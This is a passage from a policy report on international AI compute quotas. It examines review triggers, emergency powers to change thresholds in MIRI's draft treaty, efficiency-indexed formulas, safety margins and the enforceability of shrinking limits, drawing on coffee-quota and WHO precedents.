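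Requiring several indicators to agree can be more reliable than using any one of them. Suppose three independent indicators each give a false alarm 10% of the time and each detect a real acceleration 70% of the time. If any one of them can start a review, false alarms rise to 27%. If two of the three must agree, false alarms fall to about 3% and detection rises to 78%. These figures assume the indicators are independent, but a company's automation index, staff survey and benchmark scores all come from the same company, so one decision to understate progress could affect all three. A better set would combine one source from inside the companies, one from the inspectors' compute records and one from outside tests.

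### Coffee quotas and the indicator price

Governments have tied international quotas to a measured value before. For most of the 1980s, under agreements dating back to 1962, coffee-trading countries limited how much coffee each exporting member could sell to the importing members. The International Coffee Organization, which administered the agreements, calculated an indicator price from the market prices of different kinds of coffee and averaged it over 15 market days. For much of the decade the target range was 120 to 140 US cents a pound. The organisation cut the quotas by set steps when the average fell below the range, to support the price, and enlarged them when it rose above. If the price stayed high for long enough, it suspended the quotas altogether.

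Members had agreed on every part of the trigger before they knew whom the next price movement would favour. The organisation suspended the quotas in February 1986, after a drought in Brazil drove prices up. Members brought them back in October 1987, after prices had fallen.

The system broke down in July 1989, when a dispute over quota shares kept members from agreeing on terms for continuing it. The indicator was still working. Consumers increasingly wanted mild arabica beans, many of them from Central America, but larger quotas for those producers meant smaller ones for others, and Brazil, the biggest exporter, resisted. A single average price couldn't show that one kind of coffee was scarce while another was plentiful. Exporters were also selling their surplus at steep discounts to countries outside the agreement, which angered the importers who paid the higher price. Within months of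 the quotas' end, coffee prices had fallen by more than a third.

A compute quota would face both strains. A trigger can show that every quota is too loose, but it can't settle a state's claim to a larger share, and states outside the agreement would gain from its restrictions. Compute would also be harder to monitor than coffee. Traders set the coffee price in public every market day, so no member could understate it, whereas the most efficient training methods are trade secrets.

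### Setting thresholds for automation in advance

The most detailed recent proposal for agreeing on such levels beforehand concerns domestic American policy. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the term too vague to act on.

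Fist and colleagues propose to define pacing as a conditional commitment. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would write guidelines covering the thresholds, the response to each and the level of human oversight required. They don't ask anyone to commit to carrying out the guidelines. They think the main value is in getting government and industry to plan for the aftermath of an explosive rise in capabilities.

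Concrete thresholds might also help people who disagree about the future agree on rules. Someone who doubts that automation will ever speed up progress much can readily accept a rule for that case, because they expect it never to apply. The same reasoning could help two governments agree on a trigger for a quota. Fist and colleagues suggest using the American dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

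They want companies to publish measures of automation but oppose requiring this by law, and would reserve mandates for information on risk management, such as incident reports. A trigger based on voluntary figures would fail if a company stopped publishing them. They also recommend placing CAISI staff inside the companies, who could collect some of the missing data in the United States, but China would have no reason to trust the staff's reports without access of its own.

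Fist and colleagues also have doubts about pacing. Slower AI progress could delay medical cures and economic growth, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that a government or a few large companies could misuse. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the report, they write that they are not certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They add that paced research could still improve AI much faster than today, so their thresholds would probably be well above the level at which a quota had drifted too far. A quota treaty would need lower thresholds, so reviews would start more often. But a trigger that only starts a review has smaller consequences than one that redirects a company's research, because the parties can look at the evidence and leave the quota as it is.

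## Emergency powers to change a quota

A trigger starts a review, but the old quota stays in force until the review produces a new one. An emergency power would let an official change the limit at once and seek approval afterwards. Scher and colleagues include such a power in their draft treaty, but for training thresholds, not quotas. The official's change stands for thirty days, and at today's pace of progress, algorithmic efficiency changes little in that time. The difficulty is that on day 31 a single government's objection can bring back the old limit.

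### The thirty-day clause

Article III of the draft lets the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body change three limits without prior approval: the FLOP thresholds for training, the size at which a chip cluster must move into a monitored facility, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change must be time-sensitive, and "inaction" must pose "a security risk". It takes effect immediately and expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where each member has a veto, approves it.

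The draft does not define a security risk, so the Director-General alone would decide what counts as one. It also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue a change that has lapsed. If reissuing is allowed, one official could keep a cut in place indefinitely, thirty days at a time.

It is also unclear whether a Council member could cancel a change before the thirty days are up. The members' general veto over the Technical Body may apply to emergency changes, because the commentary says that the Body's rapid decisions are subject to a veto. MIRI's plain-language summary says that emergency changes last "up to thirty days", which would allow an earlier end. But the clause mentions the veto only for renewal. If the general veto applies from the first day, the emergency power would be of little use against a government that objects strongly.

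### From alarm to lapse

Suppose the thirty days are guaranteed and a developer trains a model with 10^23 FLOP at a monitored site. Tests show that it performs as well as models trained with 7.2 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to the transformer brought a gain of this size, about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. They worry about such jumps because they may come with little warning. With the new method, a run at the draft's legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method, nearly twice what DeepSeek-R1 used.

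On the first day, the Director-General divides the training thresholds by 7.2, so the ban now starts at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and monitoring at 1.4 × 10^21. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that can stay outside a monitored facility, now reach the monitoring threshold in a day instead of a week. With the new method, they could also match an old run of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days instead of two years. To make both take as long as before, the Director-General would have to cut the permitted cluster to two chips.

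States could not comply with that cut in time. When the agreement begins, they have 120 days to find their clusters and move them into declared facilities. After that, they must normally give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, although they may report an emergency transfer after it happens. Clusters of a dozen chips are also hard to find. An emergency change to a training threshold can work overnight at sites that inspectors already watch, but a change to the cluster-size threshold would probably lapse before it had much effect.

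Over the next four weeks, the Council examines the evidence. One member blocks renewal, either because it decides that the developer tuned the model to the tests or because a company in its country has a large run waiting, so the old thresholds return on day 31.

If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would rise about 1.2-fold during those thirty days. The old threshold, 7.2 times too loose when the alarm came, would be 8.4 times too loose when it returned. At ten times that pace, efficiency would rise about 4.6-fold, and the returning threshold would be 33 times too loose. The delay would also have done little to hold developers back, since a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

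The member that wanted the cut still has one defence under the draft, since its inspectors could refuse to approve the dangerous runs one at a time. They could not do this under a compute quota, because a state may use its allowance as it likes.

An emergency cut that lapses might not reduce the total compute a state uses. If the quota covers a whole year, a state that had to hold back for thirty days could make up the difference later in the year. To prevent this, an emergency order would have to cancel the unused allowance as well.

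### Pausing a run

The draft contains a second emergency power, which does not expire. If monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, the Technical Body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it judges that they can safely continue. It can also require operators to switch off chips whose use it cannot verify.

If the Council does nothing, a pause continues but a changed threshold lapses. Either member could presumably end a pause with its general veto, but it would have to act, and the other member would know it had done so.

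Pausing works best when the problem is limited to one model or one kind of training, because it leaves other developers alone, but a better method that anyone could use may call for cutting every quota. Under a quota, inspectors might count only total compute, so the parties would need a register of large runs before anyone could pause one. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators and AI companies to prepare options for pausing specific AI research workloads. Operators already know which customer is using which chips, so they could carry out an order faster than a ministry could.

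### Choosing the terms

An emergency power could let the official only tighten a limit, or also loosen it. A mistaken cut delays some work by a month, but a mistaken increase could let a developer finish a dangerous model, which would still exist after the limit came down again. This is a strong reason to allow only tightening. However, some emergencies might call for more compute, for instance to defend computer networks against an attack by AI systems. The MIRI clause does not restrict the direction of a change, so the Director-General could arguably loosen a limit as well. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that the need for consensus protects the agreement from pressure to relax its thresholds. A tighten-only rule could still let officials withdraw their own cuts early, and the draft's separate exemptions for safety evaluations and medical technology could cover urgent uses.

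The right length depends on how quickly the parties can make a permanent decision. An emergency quota also drifts if nobody updates it while it is in force:

| Length of the emergency change | Drift by the end, at today's pace | Drift by the end, at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1× | 2× |
| 30 days | 1.2× | 4.6× |
| 60 days | 1.4× | 21× |
| 90 days | 1.6× | 95× |

A thirty-day emergency power would be long enough if the reviewing body could finish within four weeks. If the review took three months, the old quota would return for two months before the new one took effect. A ninety-day power would avoid that and have little downside at today's pace, but it would triple the damage from a false alarm. If progress were ten times as fast, the official would have to tighten the limit about every two weeks to keep drift within a factor of two. The treaty would then have to specify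 whether each cut started a new thirty-day period.

Renewing a cut can require consent, as in the MIRI draft, or only the absence of an objection, as in the chemical weapons procedure. The difference can matter even with only two members, each holding a veto. A government that privately accepts a cut may not want to vote for it in public, and a delegate may be waiting for instructions from a divided cabinet. If silence counts as approval, the cut stays in force in both cases. The World Trade Organization goes further with its dispute rulings, which stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Under that rule, one Council member could keep a cut in force against the other's wishes. Neither leading power would be likely to accept this for a quota unless the cut had a firm end date.

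The parties must also decide who can declare an emergency. A single official can act quickly but is easy to pressure. In the draft, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them. If recall needs consensus, as the Council's other active decisions do, one member could block the recall of a Director-General who favoured it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single state-backed AI programme, would let both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause once the project had defined its risk thresholds. A quota body could let its inspectors, who see the evidence first, call a pause of perhaps 72 hours while the Director-General decided on a longer cut. Because some inspectors would be on loan from rival governments, the parties might require one from each side to agree to the pause.

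Reviewing emergency changes afterward would discourage careless use of the power. The draft already requires such a review when a state uses sabotage or military action against a dangerous AI project. The state must publish its purpose, the activities it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues attach no such duties to an emergency change of threshold, although these would be easy to add. Stating the conditions for stopping would be especially useful, because the Council could then use a test that both members had seen in advance to decide whether to renew or end the cut.

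The last choice is whether to compensate companies for the cut. Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it seizes, as a possible way to centralise chips. A temporary cut in permitted use is not a seizure, so a government might owe nothing for it. Paying anyway would give companies less reason to lobby against renewal. But it could also make officials reluctant to act, and companies might start risky runs knowing they would get their money back.

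The cost of an emergency cut depends on what the limit covers. Training runs at the threshold of the MIRI draft's ban are cheap, so compensating a few dozen companies for them would be cheap too. Cutting a quota on all compute would idle whole data centres. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, a 7.2-fold cut for thirty days would cost the owner of 100,000 H100s about $124 million.

### Runs under way and compute already spent

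Under the draft, a state that discovers a run above the threshold must halt it and may resume it only with the Technical Body's approval. The draft makes no exception for runs that were legal when they began. Read literally, it would require states to halt every ongoing run above the new threshold after an emergency cut, unless the Director-General granted exemptions.

Exempting every run under way would defeat the purpose of a thirty-day cut. Suppose all runs last 90 days and companies start them evenly through the year. If the order stops only new runs, a third of the existing ones finish during the thirty days, so an average of 83% of the training compute stays in use over that period.

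Pausing a training run wastes much less than cancelling it, because developers regularly save copies of the model during training and can resume from them. The company loses time and chip rent but not the work already done. The unfinished model remains a risk if it is already capable, and inspectors would need to make sure that nobody used it during the pause.

A company could also finish its run more slowly under the reduced quota. After a 7.2-fold cut, a run with 30 days of work left would take another 216 days. But a company that knew the new method could start again and reach the same capability in 90 days, because the new run would need only a seventh of the compute. The cut would therefore push companies to abandon old runs and adopt the method that prompted it.

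An emergency cut could also affect states unequally, depending on how much of their quota they had already used. If the cut came halfway through the year, one state might have used its quota at an even rate while another had saved all of it for a large run in the autumn. The table shows how much of its original annual quota each state could still use under three plausible rules if the cut lasted for the rest of the year.

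| What the 7.2-fold cut applies to | State that spent evenly | State that saved everything |
|---|---|---|
| The total for the year | Nothing, and already over the limit | 14% |
| Whatever is left | 7% | 14% |
| Future months only, leaving savings alone | 7% | 57% |

The first rule penalizes a state for using its quota normally. The third rewards hoarding, which already has an advantage because better methods let saved compute achieve more. At today's pace of improvement, an operation saved for six months achieves about 2.5 times as much. Dividing whatever is left seems the fairest of the three, and monthly quotas that expire would largely remove the problem.

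Trading in allowances would further complicate emergency cuts. The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario includes a cap-and-trade scheme for compute, which nations use to limit growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. If states could buy and sell allowances, an emergency cut would fall on whoever held them that day. A government that knew of the alarm early could sell before the cut, so the parties would have to suspend trading as soon as the Director-General began to consider one.

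The hardest problem is that one state may have the new method while its rivals do not. A proportional cut preserves the shares the parties negotiated, but not the balance of capability between them. The state whose developers found the method gets 7.2 times as much from each operation, which cancels out a 7.2-fold cut. A rival still using the old methods loses 86% of what it could do before, so it would have good reason to block renewal. If the cut applied only to the state with the new method, that state would have reason to block it instead. Sharing the method would remove the imbalance, but it would also spread the technique that the cut was meant to contain. A pause on runs that use the method avoids most of these problems, if inspectors can recognise such runs.

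### A working comparison: health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts, and then issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and vaccination. Directors-General have used this power repeatedly. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Member states do not vote on them and cannot veto them.

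The experts advise the Director-General of the World Health Organization, who decides whether to declare an emergency. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, although nine committee members were against it and six in favour. A quota body could use the same arrangement. Publishing the experts' views would make it harder for an official to invent an emergency, and a divided committee could not block a declaration.

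The three-month limit has been weak in practice because the same official can renew the recommendations. The WHO declared polio an international emergency in May 2014 and kept extending its recommendations for more than a decade. The regulations set an outer limit at the second annual assembly of member states after the declaration, but the polio recommendations outlasted it by years. The MIRI draft leaves renewal to the Council, so one official cannot make a temporary cut permanent by repeatedly renewing it.

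The WHO's recommendations are only advice, and governments have often ignored them. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the organisation advised against general bans on travel. Dozens of countries restricted travel anyway, and Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to most people from the affected countries. Many governments also restricted travel from China in early 2020 against the WHO's advice. These governments took more precautions than the WHO recommended. Under a compute quota, they would be tempted to exceed their limits, which would be harder to detect and more dangerous to others. The WHO's record is therefore better evidence that such a power can be used quickly than that it can restrain a government, and a quota body would need binding limits and inspectors.

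### Abuse and delegation

A government could use an emergency power for purposes other than safety. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. Even an order that was not openly discriminatory could do this. If one company had a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP under way and its rival had one of 3 × 10^23, a new threshold between the two would stop only the larger run. The MIRI draft lets the Director-General decide which activities are safe enough for an exemption, so an official could also cut the limit for everyone and then exempt a favoured company.

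Narrower rules would block some of these routes. The treaty could require the same percentage cut for every quota holder, based on a published measurement, and forbid new exemptions during the emergency. Between two rival countries, the veto on renewal also limits any abuse to a month. No rival can veto the renewal of a purely domestic emergency power, so courts and legislatures would have to provide the check. The objection is therefore stronger against national emergency powers than against the one in the draft.

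Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their agreement, such as centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, could help authoritarian governments. They answer that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This supports having some agreement, but it does not help a negotiator decide whether to include an emergency power. On that question, Scher and colleagues recommend careful review because overzealous officials might otherwise restrict the public for little benefit.

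The opposite objection is that the United States and China would never give an international official power over their leading companies, even for a month. The comparison with the WHO supports this objection, because states let its Director-General act alone only in issuing advice that they could ignore.

The best reply is that without the power, governments would have worse options. Under the draft, a state that has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence in breach of the rules may sabotage or attack the project as a last resort. Except in an emergency, it must first try sanctions and other pressure. An immediate thirty-day cut would give both governments time to examine the evidence before either considered an attack. The cut would limit their independence much less than the rest of the draft, which already puts foreign inspectors in their data centres.

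If the leading powers still refused, each could pass a law allowing its own government to cut its companies' compute within hours. The Director-General would only recommend when to use this power, and inspectors could confirm that both sides had complied. This would be a weaker safeguard than a binding order, because either government could decline and each might wait for the other to move first. But the two governments could rehearse the procedure long before they agreed on a quota, using the secure communication channels that Scher and colleagues propose for an early stage of cooperation.

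## Quotas that adjust by formula, and safety margins

An emergency cut depends on one official's judgement and, after thirty days, on a vote. The parties to a compute quota could avoid both by agreeing on a formula that automatically lowers the quota as training efficiency rises, or by setting the quota so far below the dangerous level that training within it would become dangerous only after years of progress. At today's pace, either could work for a few years. If progress compounded, the formula would need very fast measurements of efficiency, and a margin meant to last two and a half years would run out in less than 16 months.

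### A limit tied to measured efficiency

Let E(t) be training efficiency at time t and C(t) the limit. The simplest formula is

C(t) = C(0) × E(0)/E(t)

The limit halves each time efficiency doubles, so a state's allowance yields the same capability as before. A limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP falls to about 1.6 × 10^24 after a 64-fold gain. That gain would take 27 months if efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, or 15 months in the compounding scenario.

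To apply the formula, a technical body would choose a reference model when the treaty began and estimate the least compute needed to match it. It would repeat the estimate every month and scale the original limit by the ratio of the new estimate to the first. The new limit would take effect without a vote, under laws the parties had already passed.

Adjusting quotas by formula removes the negotiation, but measuring efficiency still takes time. If the body measured monthly and published two weeks later, each limit would be up to six weeks out of date when the next one replaced it. At today's pace, efficiency rises about 1.3-fold in six weeks, but at ten times that pace it would rise tenfold. To keep the increase near twofold at the faster pace, the body would have to measure every week and publish within another week.

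The body should always compare efficiency with the original reference, not with last month's figure. An error in one month's estimate then disappears when the next one replaces it. If the body instead multiplied monthly changes together, a 10% overestimate each month would make the limit three times too strict after a year. But a fixed reference goes out of date, because developers eventually stop training models that weak. The parties would have to agree on a new reference every year or two, ideally at a scheduled review.

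*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on domestic regulation, describes another kind of automatic limit. Regulators would set the threshold at the most compute used to train any model so far, or at a tenth of that amount. The threshold would rise as training runs grew, which suits a rule meant to keep the largest models under scrutiny. It would not work for a ban on training above the threshold, because nobody could legally train a larger model and the limit would stop rising.

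The same paper treats efficiency gains as an upper bound on how quickly a limit has to fall, because society may get better at defending itself, and a model with the same capabilities may then pose less risk. The parties could allow for this by raising the ratio E(0)/E(t) to a power below 1. With a power of one-half, a 64-fold gain would cut the limit eightfold. This makes sense for risks such as cyberattacks, where defenders can also use AI, but less so if the treaty exists to prevent superintelligence, because nobody knows how to adapt to that.

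### A decline scheduled in advance

The parties could also agree at the start that the limit will fall at a set rate, so that nothing has to be measured. If they assume that efficiency rises a-fold a year, the limit after t years is C(0)/a^t. Companies would know every future limit on the day the treaty began, which is not possible with a formula based on measurements. But if the assumed rate is wrong, the error in the limit grows every year. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and assumes a 6.3-fold annual gain, so the scheduled limit after two years is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in every row.

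| True gain per year | Limit needed after two years | Scheduled limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.4× too strict |
| 6.3× | 2.5 × 10^24 | Correct |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.5× too loose |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 91× too loose |

With the formula, a twofold measurement error would make the limit too strict or too loose by a factor of two in each row, and the error would not grow with time. The formula would also respond to acceleration, which a schedule cannot do. In the compounding scenario, the scheduled limit would be too loose by a factor of only about two after a year, but by a factor of more than 35 after 17 months.

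As with emergency changes, a limit that is too loose does more lasting harm than one that is too strict. This is a reason to schedule a steep decline in the quota and require a vote to slow it. A state that wanted more compute would then have to produce evidence that efficiency was rising slowly.

The parties could also combine the methods by applying whichever limit was lower, the scheduled one or the measured one. The schedule would then apply if a government stopped supplying data, and the formula would apply if progress sped up. Combining them would not help if efficiency rose more slowly than expected, because the scheduled limit would then be the lower one.

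### Disputes over E

A government that disliked the formula's result would probably challenge E, which even honest researchers can define in more than one way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability from the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. The formula uses the first figure, but researchers can estimate it from the second if they know how much capability extra compute adds. If the parties estimated that effect at 0.20 units instead of the paper's 0.168, the same year of progress would count as a 4.4-fold gain instead of a sixfold one.

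A quota poses a difficulty that a training threshold does not, because it also covers inference, whose efficiency rises at its own rate. Suppose a state uses half its compute for training and half for inference, and over a year training becomes 6 times as efficient and inference 50 times. The state could then do last year's work with about one-eleventh of the compute. If it kept splitting its compute equally, it could do 28 times as much work. Either number is a reasonable measure of the gain, but using the first would cut the quota 11-fold and using the second would cut it 28-fold, so the treaty would have to specify the calculation.

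*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators not yet use "effective compute", which multiplies a run's FLOP by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Researchers disagree about which performance test to use and whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning. Checking the figure may require access to a company's trade secrets, and publishing it could show rivals how far the company has advanced. The paper suggests that a standard basket of tests might one day make the measure as routine as GDP per capita.

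Companies and governments also have more reason to understate efficiency under a formula than under a trigger, because the measured efficiency changes the limit directly. The published E would then tend to be too low and the quota too loose, especially for a state that kept its best method secret.

Using several estimates would limit the damage. If American, Chinese and neutral laboratories each measured E and the treaty used the median, no single laboratory could push the result outside the range of the other two. For example, the median of 5, 6 and 16 is 6, while the average is 9. The median would not help if all three laboratories missed the same method.

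The parties would probably also limit how far the quota could move in one step, so that a bad measurement could not suddenly shut down an industry. Suppose the formula could at most halve the quota each month. A method that raised efficiency 7.2-fold, as the switch to the transformer did, would then need three monthly steps, and the quota would still be 3.6 times too loose after the first. Under this cap, the formula would also fall behind once efficiency doubled in less than a month, which happens around month 15 in the compounding scenario. An emergency power could override the cap after a confirmed jump in efficiency.

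If a rule allowed the limit only to fall, random errors in the estimates would tighten it even if efficiency stood still. For example, if each monthly estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.5, the highest of twelve estimates would be almost twice the true value, and the limit would fall accordingly. Averaging a few months of estimates would reduce this effect but would also slow the response to real changes in efficiency.

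Chips might eventually apply the formula themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes designs in which a chip has an allowance that shrinks with every calculation, and the chip stops working unless it receives a new authorisation. Each authorisation could include the latest quota. No working prototype exists. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips would have the feature. Governments that import chips would also object to anyone else being able to switch those chips off.

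### How long a safety margin lasts

A safety margin needs no measurements after the treaty begins. The parties estimate how much compute a dangerous model would need, divide that by some factor and ban anything above the result. The margin lasts until efficiency has risen by the same factor.

| Margin | Steady pace | One-off speed-up that fades | Compounding acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 15 months | 6 months | 11 months |
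| 100× | 30 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| 1,000× | 45 months | 32 months | 17.5 months |
| 10,000× | 60 months | 58 months | 18 months |

At a steady pace, each tenfold increase in the safety margin adds 15 months of protection. If acceleration compounds, raising the margin from 100-fold to 1,000-fold adds less than two months, and the next tenfold increase adds about three weeks. A larger margin therefore protects well against a rate that is higher than expected, but hardly at all against one that keeps rising.

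Some of the margin may also be gone before the agreement starts. MIRI imagined its draft taking effect one or two years after publication. At today's pace, that delay would reduce a 100-fold margin to 16-fold after one year or 2.5-fold after two. Improvements that developers make to a finished model use up more of it. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests a buffer of about tenfold for these improvements. With that buffer set aside, a 100-fold margin would last only 15 months at today's pace.

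A margin would be most useful alongside a formula, which would handle ordinary progress and leave the margin to cover only surprises. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a six-week delay would use up a factor of ten of the margin, and an undetected 7.2-fold jump would bring the total to 72. A 100-fold margin would narrowly cover both.

Safety margins work much better for training thresholds than for quotas. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. A threshold with a 100-fold margin bans any single training run above 10^25 FLOP and doesn't restrict other uses of compute. A quota with the same margin would allow a state only 10^25 FLOP a year for all uses, about what 320 H100s can perform in that time. No government would accept that, so a treaty with a quota would need to apply the margin to a separate training threshold.

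### Why MIRI would start below the frontier

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. By one estimate, the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP when MIRI published the draft, about 500 times the limit. MIRI's staff do not think today's models pose the kind of danger the treaty is meant to prevent. They would still set the limit below the compute used to train those models, mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

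Researchers can predict how well a larger model will guess the next word in a text, but that score is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Such predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI's staff compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

They also think current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there are signs that AI is speeding up research inside the companies. Finally, training with 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model by the time the treaty takes effect than it does now.

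A different goal would justify a different number. Someone worried about job losses might want to stop any model from surpassing today's best. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes is well beyond the current frontier, so its margin reflects uncertainty about how far. It says it is not attached to the exact figures.

MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Its draft reduces the loss by letting people keep using existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and by inviting exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Companies could keep selling their current models, but the benefits of better general models would be delayed. Lowering the limit further would also affect people who don't develop AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a study finding that thresholds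 low enough to block attacks by miniature AI systems would disrupt many ordinary academic and business uses.

Users would lose less under a formula than one might expect from the falling quotas. If inference became more efficient at the same rate as training, a state whose quota had fallen 64-fold could still answer as many requests as at the start, with models of the same quality, but it would lose the growth it would otherwise have had.

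### When the limit becomes too small to enforce

Both methods depend on inspectors being able to enforce the resulting limit. A site with 10,000 H100s can do about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day run, and smaller sites can do proportionally less. The table shows when a limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls according to the formula reaches the amount a site of each size can do in 90 days.

| Site | FLOP in 90 days | Reached at a steady pace | Reached with compounding acceleration |
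|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 7.8 × 10^24 | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 H100s | 7.8 × 10^23 | 32 months | 16 months |
| 16 H100s | 1.2 × 10^23 | 43 months | 17 months |

Satellites can reliably find only the first of these. Below that size, inspectors would depend on records of who owns which chips. At the bottom of the table, the limit reaches the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. The formula would keep lowering the limit after that, but inspectors could no longer check compliance unless the parties also lowered the cluster size permitted outside those facilities.

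The MIRI draft starts close to this point, since 16 H100s running for two years could reach the amount of compute it bans, although a run that long would be unprecedented and someone might notice it. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably cannot monitor clusters of this size reliably, and that a higher threshold would be better if enforcement were the only concern.

Other drafts leave a wider safety margin. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), and Aguirre above 10^18 (about 1,000). Both drafts ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The largest site without a licence would need more than 300 years to reach that limit under the first draft and 32 years under the second. After a 64-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, it could match the same run in five years under the first and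 six months under the second. Much of the wider margin comes from the drafts' higher limit on training runs, which is too high if models below it are already dangerous.

### The argument of *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett warns that efficiency gains could make compute limits unworkable. A training limit restrains AI only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit are safe, and better algorithms weaken both conditions. Governments that respond by tracking smaller clusters have to deal with more owners and inspect more intrusively. Each further efficiency gain repeats the problem until the clusters are too small to monitor.

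Any chips that governments have already lost track of bring that point closer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If even 1% of the median stayed outside a treaty, those 6,600 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 175 days. After a 64-fold efficiency gain, they could reach the same capability in less than three days.

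The pace of algorithmic progress also affects how much hardware inspectors must find on the first day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. At today's 6.3-fold rate, it would need about 250. The report concludes that monitoring must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or keep expanding.

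Barnett gives no date for the end point, and his argument depends on gains continuing at small scale. The main reply is that finding better methods takes large experiments, so a limit on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. One participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, guessed that heavy limits on compute would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on their own, even if work on algorithms continued. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A third objected that researchers who could still share ideas freely would probably find an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. None of them supported these claims with a calculation.

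*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tests the reply against history. It estimates the compute behind past innovations and counts how many would have been possible under various caps, including caps on the number of chips each researcher may use. It finds that caps may slow progress but are unlikely to slow it dramatically on their own. Doubling a cap would also make little difference.

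That is evidence against relying on a quota to maintain its own effectiveness. But a count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate accounted for most of the gains they measured. The count also shows only that researchers could have developed an idea with little compute, not that they would have recognised its value without seeing it work in a large model.

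A quota on total compute would also limit deployment, so it would still restrict economic and military uses after a training threshold had stopped working. A small hidden cluster might train a capable model but could not serve millions of customers or run millions of automated researchers. This is a good reason to prefer a quota if the parties mainly fear that a rival will pull ahead. A quota offers much less protection against a model that could do catastrophic harm with only a few copies, because a handful of GPUs can run them.

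Barnett advises governments to keep the number of untracked chips small while they still can, by looking for existing stockpiles, keeping chip production in the hands of a few suppliers, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. These measures would let inspectors enforce a lower limit, so a formula or margin would last longer, but they would not slow the algorithmic gains. He thinks governments would probably also need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

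## Slowing the research instead of speeding up the reviews

Triggers, emergency powers and formulas help the parties react faster when training efficiency rises. Barnett's view that governments would also have to restrict research suggests another approach, which is to slow that rise enough for ordinary meetings to keep the compute quota up to date. A quota already slows it somewhat, because automated researchers and their experiments run on the chips it limits. Several recent proposals would go further by capping the compute that companies use for research or banning some kinds of research.

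### What a slower pace buys

If the parties tolerate a twofold drift, the review interval and the decision lag together can last as long as algorithmic efficiency takes to double. Slowing the gains lengthens the doubling time but not the lag, so all the added time can go to the interval. With a three-month lag, halving today's pace would lengthen the longest interval fourfold, from 1.5 months to six.

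| Pace of efficiency gains | Efficiency doubling time | Longest interval, one-month lag | Longest interval, six-month lag | Longest interval, 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | impossible | impossible |
| Half of today's | 9 months | 8 months | 3 months | impossible |
| A third | 13.5 months | 12.5 months | 7.5 months | impossible |
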